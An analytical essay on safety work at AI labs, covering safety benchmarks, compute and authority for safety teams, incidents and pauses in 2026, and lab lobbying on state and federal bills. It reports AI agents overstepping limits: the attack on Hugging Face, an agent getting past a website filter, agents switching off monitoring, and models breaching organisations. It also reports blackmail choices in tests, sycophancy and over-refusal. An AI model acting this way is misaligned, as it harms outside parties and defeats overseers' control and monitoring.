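A lab can also improve its image by safetywashing. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting BBQ Disambiguated as a safety measure. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its creators included the disambiguated version, which tests question answering, only for comparison. Companies have an obvious motive to safetywash when the public or regulators are watching them closely, but researchers can contribute without meaning to. According to Ren and colleagues, people often accept work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research even when it could pass for an ordinary capabilities paper if someone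 else had written it.

Outside organisations may also improve a lab's reputation. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours was advertising lab jobs that had little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours removed one job he had flagged, but disagreed with his main claim and replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. Another reader then asked whether such recommendations make the labs look better than they deserve. They probably do to some extent, at least among people who trust 80,000 Hours. A junior researcher who takes such a job adds very little to the lab's reputation, though a famous one may add a lot.

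### What do safety benchmarks measure?

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether common tests of safety measure anything different from general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so most of the information fits into a single number. They found it with principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum of the test results that varies most from model to model:

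$$C_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i,12}$$

Here $C_i$ is the capabilities score of model $i$, each $z$ is the model's result on one test, converted to a scale common to all the tests, and each $w$ is that test's weight. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. A large model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, while a very small one, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, scored −7.56.

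They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they then ranked the models by safety and compared that ranking with the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
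| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
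| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The general-ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates more strongly than that with general ability adds little to an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capabilities and computing power. A company could train a larger model, get a better result on TruthfulQA and announce progress on safety. The more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more about weapons, as the bottom of the table shows, which is worrying for a different reason.

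Those models are now old, and newer studies have more mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models act dangerously in areas such as hacking, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on Ren and colleagues' scale) between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. *PropensityBench* uses that rating as a measure of general capability, though Ren and colleagues had classed LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

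Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge did better on customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were not consistently safer. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour), but this weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models also vanished when they had 18. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 models, so the exact percentages in the table may also change with a larger sample.

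In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of 53 models, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests measured something separate. These findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ tracked reasoning better than bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models and found that eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct abilities, which is a good reason to distrust any single safety score.

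Even a very high correlation doesn't mean a line of research is harmful. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but teaching a child to read doesn't make her feet grow. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but research that makes a given model more truthful doesn't necessarily make it better at mathematics or coding. Ren and colleagues compared different models, but to find out whether safety research accelerates progress, a researcher would have to apply a safety technique to a model, see what else improved, and then ask what the lab did with the result.

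A high correlation with capabilities is better evidence that safety research is unnecessary than that it speeds up capabilities. As Ren and colleagues point out, if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should probably work on problems that will remain. A low correlation doesn't show that research is harmless. Resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation with capabilities in 2024, but as Sydney suggested, companies can't easily sell a chatbot that users can talk into being abusive.

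### Does the research help more than it hurts?

Rogero thinks that most safety work at the labs either enables further scaling or serves as an excuse for it, without addressing the hard problems of aligning AI that is smarter than people. He credits Anthropic and DeepMind with important research, including on interpretability and on models that only pretend to be aligned. But he expects labs to use whatever they can from such research to build stronger models, since they put most of their effort into that. Ellen is more pessimistic, and doubts that anyone can find general methods for containing AI systems while engineers keep making them more complex.

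Christiano still thinks that work on RLHF and its successors lowers risk on balance, but he denies that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as a model not giving users information it seems to have. Some of Rogero's readers also objected that a lab without alignment researchers is unlikely to align its models. Rogero answered that capabilities staff could follow a good manual written by outsiders, and that labs should not be scaling at all until one exists.

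A rough calculation helps show where they disagree. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, so that each lost week adds about 0.1 points. To break even, research that brings dangerous AI forward by three days would have to lower the risk by about 0.04 points, and research that brings it forward by six weeks would have to lower it by about 0.6 points. Someone who thinks a line of alignment research has a real chance of working on dangerous systems may find even the second figure easy to reach, while someone who agrees with Rogero that it won't work on such systems would put the benefit near zero and think even a three-day speedup does more harm than good.

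Whether RLHF sped up AI progress by days or weeks therefore matters less than whether it helps with systems much more capable than today's, and nobody has been able to test that. Christiano's point that safety research is a small part of total progress gives some reassurance about the average project, but it can't settle the question on its own, because RLHF may have been an exception and a few exceptions could account for most of the harm.

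### Which safety work accelerates most?

Of the safety work done at labs, training methods that make models more helpful probably speed up capabilities most. RLHF directly improved a product, and other labs could use the method. RLHF is now standard practice, so scalable oversight may be the greater concern today. It could help engineers train models on problems whose answers people can't easily check.

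Guardrails probably come next. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests or resist jailbreaks lets a company sell to cautious customers and release models it might otherwise hold back. But it does little to make the next model more capable, and it can make the current one less useful. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

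Interpretability is harder to rank because it could in principle lead to a large gain in efficiency, which would make it worse than guardrails. Without a clear example, though, it seems reasonable to treat it as less of a concern than guardrails. Tests for dangerous capabilities rank about the same as interpretability. A bad result can delay a release, but the tests can also speed up capabilities if engineers train on them, so a tester has reason to ask who else in the company will have access to the tasks.

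Research on how models deceive people is less useful for improving capabilities. Catching a model that behaves well only when watched doesn't make it better at writing code, though a reliable fix would make customers more willing to trust it with important work.

Information security probably accelerates progress least. It may win the lab some customers who have secrets to protect, but it doesn't improve the model, and it helps prevent a theft that could suddenly create another competitor.

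## How much say do safety teams have at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic?

Much of the benefit of safety work depends on whether the lab acts on it. A lab may never use a better method its researcher finds for catching deceptive models, or may release a model unchanged after a tester shows that it helps people make weapons. So anyone weighing the good a safety job might do against the chance that it might speed up AI development needs to know how much say safety staff have.

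Safety researchers need enough colleagues to do the work and enough computing power to run or retrain large models, though the teams that build stronger models want the same chips. They also need the right to publish, including results that embarrass their employer, so that researchers elsewhere can check and use their findings. They need to reach the company's leaders before those leaders make decisions. Somebody who puts safety first also needs the power to delay or stop a release.

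When a lab does stop something, the reason may be a government order or another company catching the lab's agents breaking in, rather than the lab's own safety staff. The power to stop a release also doesn't prevent harm that happens earlier, during training or testing, as it did several times in 2026.

### OpenAI's promise of compute and its reorganisations

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI was buying chips quickly. If its computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

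In May 2024, people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that its compute had never come close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike resigned the same month, writing on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining researchers into other groups.

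We know more about this case than most because the promise included a number and someone it was made to publicly complained. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI today because the people who run safety there have changed several times. In October 2024 the company disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very powerful AI. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded another team, Mission Alignment.

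OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

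Such a merger can help safety staff. If they work alongside the people who train a model, they may be able to fix a problem early, when it takes less work. But Glaese now has to weigh research deadlines against safety tests herself, and she can settle disputes that two executives might once have taken to their boss.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, soon afterwards, at the end of July. Constantin (2026) reports in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the team still exists, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. No jobs seem to have been lost. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cyber, but the two sides disagree about whether that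 arrangement still amounts to a team.

Whether anyone still combines the results matters more for safety staff. Constantin thinks no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain has it. If she can take a worrying combination of results to the board, OpenAI may have lost little, but outsiders can't tell whether she can.

### Did safety staff cause OpenAI's pauses?

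News of the merger came out on 10 July 2026, one day before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. The merger therefore can't have been a response to the attack, and it was too recent to have done much to cause it. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's first failure was in monitoring, because safety staff couldn't stop an attack they didn't know about.

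On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release. These delays must have been expensive, but they followed a public attack on another company, so they don't show that worried staff could have obtained the same pause in June.

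OpenAI's next pause followed an incident it detected itself, according to the Press Trust of India. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit which websites it could reach, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the first account is right, someone was watching the run closely and the company acted within days, which is what safety staff would want.

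The best evidence that OpenAI acts on safety findings came a few days later. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny by then, and the same result might have counted for less a year earlier.

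It isn't clear who inside OpenAI made these decisions. Safety staff probably produced or reviewed the results that led OpenAI to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't mean they made the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews such evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by a panel of seven experts, recommends removing that power.

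### What can OpenAI's board do?

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted him out kept a seat. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't keep him out when employees and investors wanted him back.

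OpenAI's board now has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), the committee has the final say on whether the company releases a new model. On paper, this gives it a veto that doesn't depend on Altman. InternetUA also noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, so it's hard to know how firmly he uses that veto.

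A committee that meets to approve a release may be several months too late, because models also pose risks during training, testing and internal use. Outside testing of OpenAI's models "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", according to an answer quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agent that reached the outside chatbot were in testing or training at the time.

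In September, Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 after his work on RLHF, joined the nonprofit board and this committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, numbers he calls subjective. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable, and he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it substantially.

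Safety staff at OpenAI now have a director, Christiano, who can follow their results in detail and takes the worst outcomes seriously. But he has only one seat, and Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company. Christiano says his decision to join neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and asks people to judge all AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his appointment does not yet show much about OpenAI's approach to safety.

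### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The 31-page complaint also accuses the company of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight" (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

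The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that this way of developing and testing models is a public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the complaint. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The state also alleges that agents obtained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

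OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

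No court has ruled on any of this, and Bonta's statement about culture is an accusation. The news reports describe weak safeguards and misleading claims, but not safety staff who warned their managers and were overruled. Internal documents could show whether that happened, if the case goes far enough for the state to obtain them.

Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI's staff can evidently publish at least some findings that hurt the company. But if a state uses those findings in court, OpenAI's lawyers may ask it to publish fewer of them.

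### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's safety teams have had a quieter history, at least in public. Team members Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan described their work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). One group did alignment research, including interpretability and scalable oversight. Another, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the company's safety framework. The teams had access to senior leadership through their executive sponsor, Shane Legg, a co-founder who had worried about AI since before DeepMind existed. The teams grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024.

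More recent staffing numbers are poor because the early 2026 estimate doesn't separate DeepMind's safety staff from Anthropic's. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind hasn't publicly promised compute to its safety researchers, so it can't be accused of breaking such a promise, but outsiders also don't know how much compute those researchers get.

Google DeepMind's safety teams publish a lot, including tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for studying the inner workings of Gemma (Google's family of open models), and a 145-page plan in 2025 for making very capable AI safe. But the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025) that the company had made publishing harder that year, with stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on some papers. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look less capable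 or less safe than its rivals. A person close to DeepMind said the company doesn't block papers about security flaws.

Another dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in March 2025, weeks before publishing its safety documentation. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking an international commitment on transparency, while Google said it had kept its promises. If Google's safety staff wanted the documentation published first, they didn't get their way, but there is no public sign that they pressed for it.

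Of the three companies, DeepMind is the least clear about who could stop a model. Under its framework, internal councils review dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body can halt deployment without the executives' agreement, and it recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, a stronger claim than any of the other companies made, but the claim is less reassuring when outsiders don't know who enforces the framework.

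Google also has authority over DeepMind. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because its founders thought one company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks. Even if Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, listens carefully to his safety teams, he may have to defend a delay to Google's management, which has a search business to protect.

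There is no well-documented case of DeepMind's safety staff stopping a release. United Daily News reported that Google shelved its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in 2026, but it is unclear whether safety played any part. DeepMind may have had fewer serious incidents than OpenAI or Anthropic, settled its disagreements earlier, or disclosed less, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders were worried about AI before they ran the company, so its safety researchers probably have less trouble getting them to listen. Leike moved there after leaving OpenAI. But having sympathetic leaders doesn't mean that safety researchers can overrule them.

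At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also moved engineers to security work that month. Like OpenAI's August pause, these steps came after the damage. But they show that Anthropic was willing to take people off other projects, which is probably a bigger sacrifice for a fast-growing company than writing a new policy document.

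The six-week delay to Anthropic's next main training run is more impressive because no particular accident forced the company to announce it. We don't know whether its safety staff asked for the delay or Amodei decided on it himself.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder like the chief executive, took over as that officer in 2024. So two co-founders who own a good deal of the company could approve its most profitable products. A member of the safety team who disagreed with both of them had no obvious way to stop a release, though the two may well have been the most careful people available.

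The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would have helped in such a disagreement. A junior employee could have pointed to the written conditions for a pause and asked why the company wasn't following them. Now the employee has to persuade executives that a pause is wise, which is harder when the executives know much more about the company's finances and rivals. The Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to restore the pledge, and notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that companies are doing this before governments have replaced voluntary promises with anything durable.

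A board oversees Anthropic's executives, alongside the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the trust would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of directors, who could replace a reckless chief executive. But the trust has no vote on individual releases, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of it overruling management. OpenAI's board looked stronger than this before November 2023, so it would be unwise to rely on Anthropic's arrangement before a crisis has tested it.

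Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Officials may have cared more about who could use the model than about an accident, so the order doesn't prove that Anthropic's own process for approving the release was too lax.

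The safety team has less control over military work. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. But the institute notes that when reporters asked Amodei, the chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. His safety staff are unlikely to be able to find out if he can't.

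### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI show how much less say a safety team can have. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey. Meta does better, with a more detailed framework and rewards for people who find certain dangerous flaws in its models, but the institute criticises it for suppressing dissent and enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If so, even a company with a low grade sometimes delays a release, so a single delay is weak evidence of how much influence safety staff have.

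### What could ten people do?

At a company like xAI, a new safety employee might be one of very few. Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, has described an imaginary company in a similar position. It talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, and only ten people there are really worried. Because they have little influence within the company, they need to choose measures that demand so little of it that letting them carry on is easier than firing them.

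Shlegeris suggested that the ten might get about 3% of the company's computing power, though they would be only 1% of its roughly 1,000 researchers. A colleague had argued for a higher figure because many of the group's requests, such as monitoring how staff use models internally, would seem reasonable even to people who don't worry about AI takeover.

Others thought 3% was much too high. One critic with experience at Google also started from 1% but lowered it to 0.3%, because safety teams usually need less compute than teams that train large models, and a careless company would think their work less useful than its other research. The critic allowed perhaps 1% for ten exceptionally well-chosen people. At a company that spends $1 billion a year on compute, 3% is $30 million and 0.3% is $3 million. Another critic doubted that a company in a hurry would give so much to people working on a topic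 it didn't care about, and thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment.

Even the critic who guessed 0.3% thought a team could do useful safety research with it. The two sides disagreed more about whether the ten could get the rest of the company to change how it works. Several people who know the labs from inside think nearly every useful precaution makes somebody else's job harder, so ten good researchers without political skill might achieve very little. The colleague who had argued for 3% accepted that some of the ten would need to be unusually good at politics.

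Shlegeris usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, because basic precautions there may depend on one or two people. He doesn't think this applies to Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable measures in place, although Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that people elsewhere can use. His argument is persuasive for a careless company that lets safety staff do their work, but much weaker for one that ignores its own test results, because an additional employee would have no more success in getting anyone to read them.

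### How do the companies compare?

The table compares the three labs on each aspect of how much say their safety teams have. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute, and the staff figures from the rough early-2026 estimate.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety | Promised 20% of its 2023 stock, reportedly never delivered | No public figure | No public figure |
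| Safety staff | About 200 | Part of about 170 shared with Anthropic | Part of about 170 shared with DeepMind |
| Publishing | Has published damaging findings about its own agents | Publishes a lot, with stricter vetting since 2025 | Has disclosed its own models' break-ins |
| Access to leaders | Safety teams report to the vice president of research and safety | A co-founder sponsored the safety teams in 2024 | Co-founders made the main safety decisions themselves |
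| Who can stop a release | Executives or a board committee | Unclear | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) |
| Clearest case of restraint | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests | None well documented | Delayed its next main training run by six weeks |
| Own account of its framework | Implementation in progress | Fully implemented | Substantially implemented |
| Governance grade | C | C- | B |
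| Existential safety grade | D+ | D | D+ |
| Overall grade | C | C | C+ |

Anthropic narrowly ranks first overall, but none of the three does well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. Meta received a D+ overall and xAI an F. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

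The grades are out of date in important ways because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI merged safety into research, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, or any of the pauses happened. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit, but METR's researchers have since started working inside the company. OpenAI's C grade could now be too generous, given the incidents, or too harsh, given the shelved model.

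The reviewers also lacked much of what a job seeker would want to know. They worked mainly from public documents and a survey that companies filled in themselves, and the institute admits it had to assume official reports were true. It can't always tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. It had too little information to judge how much companies spend on protecting model weights, and it warns that its method may undervalue safety culture. None of the grades measures how much compute a safety team gets or what happens when its leader tells an executive to wait.

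The institute also has its own views. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. That indicator is too small a part of the score to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI. But Anthropic leads OpenAI by only about 0.4 points on a scale that goes up to 4.3, and reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator within a category. That lead isn't a reliable basis for choosing between the two labs.

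A newer tracker compares models instead of companies. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, doing worst. Such results can show whether a company's safety work is reaching its products, but not whether the safety team had to fight for that work or whether the company would have released the model without it.

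Outside auditors might be able to find out how much say safety teams have. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). With access to internal records, an auditor could count how often safety staff asked for more compute or a later release, and how often they got it.

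## Whose interests do governance and policy jobs at a lab serve?

An outside auditor at a lab would deal mostly with its internal governance staff, who write and apply the safety framework. Public policy staff lobby legislators.

Governance and policy staff both work for a company that loses money when it delays a model, but the conflict of interest is more serious in public policy. An internal reviewer who is too lenient weakens one company's safeguards, and outsiders can at least compare that company's published framework with what it does later. A lobbyist helps write rules that also apply to competitors, and may persuade legislators to give up a power they would need if the company made a bad mistake.

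Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, would exempt any developer with less than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, unless it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. This gives little support to critics' common suspicion that the big labs want rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. The greater worry is that a lab will argue for rules that are too weak for everyone, including itself.

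### How a company policy becomes law

Internal governance work matters more now that some of it has legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other labs already did. So a policy that a few employees wrote for one company in 2023 helped shape a state law, which is probably the best argument for taking such a job.

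The same history can support the critics. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that modest state bills modelled on industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. This may be because labs showed legislators what was workable, or because legislators passed only what the labs would accept.

SB 53 also lets each company decide what its framework contains. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). Anthropic said that companies could no longer quietly abandon their transparency commitments. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic kept its transparency commitment by doing this openly, but the law did not stop it from dropping the pledge.

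Anthropic's June proposals would give internal staff more legal backing. Labs would have to publish a risk report every six months, name an officer responsible for the framework and certify each year that they had followed it. Lying about compliance would be illegal. An employee under pressure to tone down a report could then warn an executive about penalties, which may work better than appealing to the company's values.

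### What the labs did about state bills

California's SB 1047, a stronger predecessor of SB 53, would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols. It would also have made them more liable for catastrophes that better protocols could have prevented, and let the attorney general go to court before any harm occurred. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm.

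Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. It still objected to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and it thought the whistleblower protections were too broad. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Anthropic's policy staff had helped weaken a bill that still didn't become law, although nobody knows whether the original version would have had a better chance.

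OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 outright. It argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China, and that state rules might drive engineers out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing rules on biological and nuclear risks. But the federal bills OpenAI said it supported dealt with a testing institute, computing for researchers and AI education, so they were poor substitutes for duties on labs. Anthropic had warned Newsom that Congress might not act in time, and Congress still has not acted more than two years later.

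Google left less of a public trail. It sent Wiener a letter of concern about SB 1047, as did Meta, according to ThePrint.

SB 53 met less opposition than SB 1047. OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill, did not oppose this one but asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable European or federal arrangements. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after securing changes that made it milder and closer to SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

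Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed again in 2026, over a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic said the bill would raise safety standards, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and asked for something closer to an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Money has also gone to both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the group has campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

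Someone who wanted to lobby for state safety laws would have had more chance at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But Anthropic has repeatedly resisted giving governments a strong power to stop a model before it does harm. In 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on an AI safety bill. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Sources cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* said disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Anthropic wanted labs to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

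### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a small number of congressional offices. It would require labs to test their most capable models, publish the findings, maintain a security programme and submit to independent evaluation. It would also let the government stop a lab from developing, releasing or internally using a dangerous model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe what the government would have to do:

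1. The Commerce Department identifies a foreseeable and imminent risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
2. The Commerce Secretary approves a detailed case and takes it to a federal court in Washington. The government must explain how and when the catastrophe could happen, and prove that nothing less restrictive would prevent it.
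3. The judge decides the case afresh, without deferring to the department.
4. If the judge agrees, the order lasts 45 days. To renew it, the government has to prove the whole case again.

No other federal agency could halt a model on its own authority, though the government would keep existing tools such as export controls.

The word "imminent" is the biggest problem. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would clearly count as imminent. The judge would also have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

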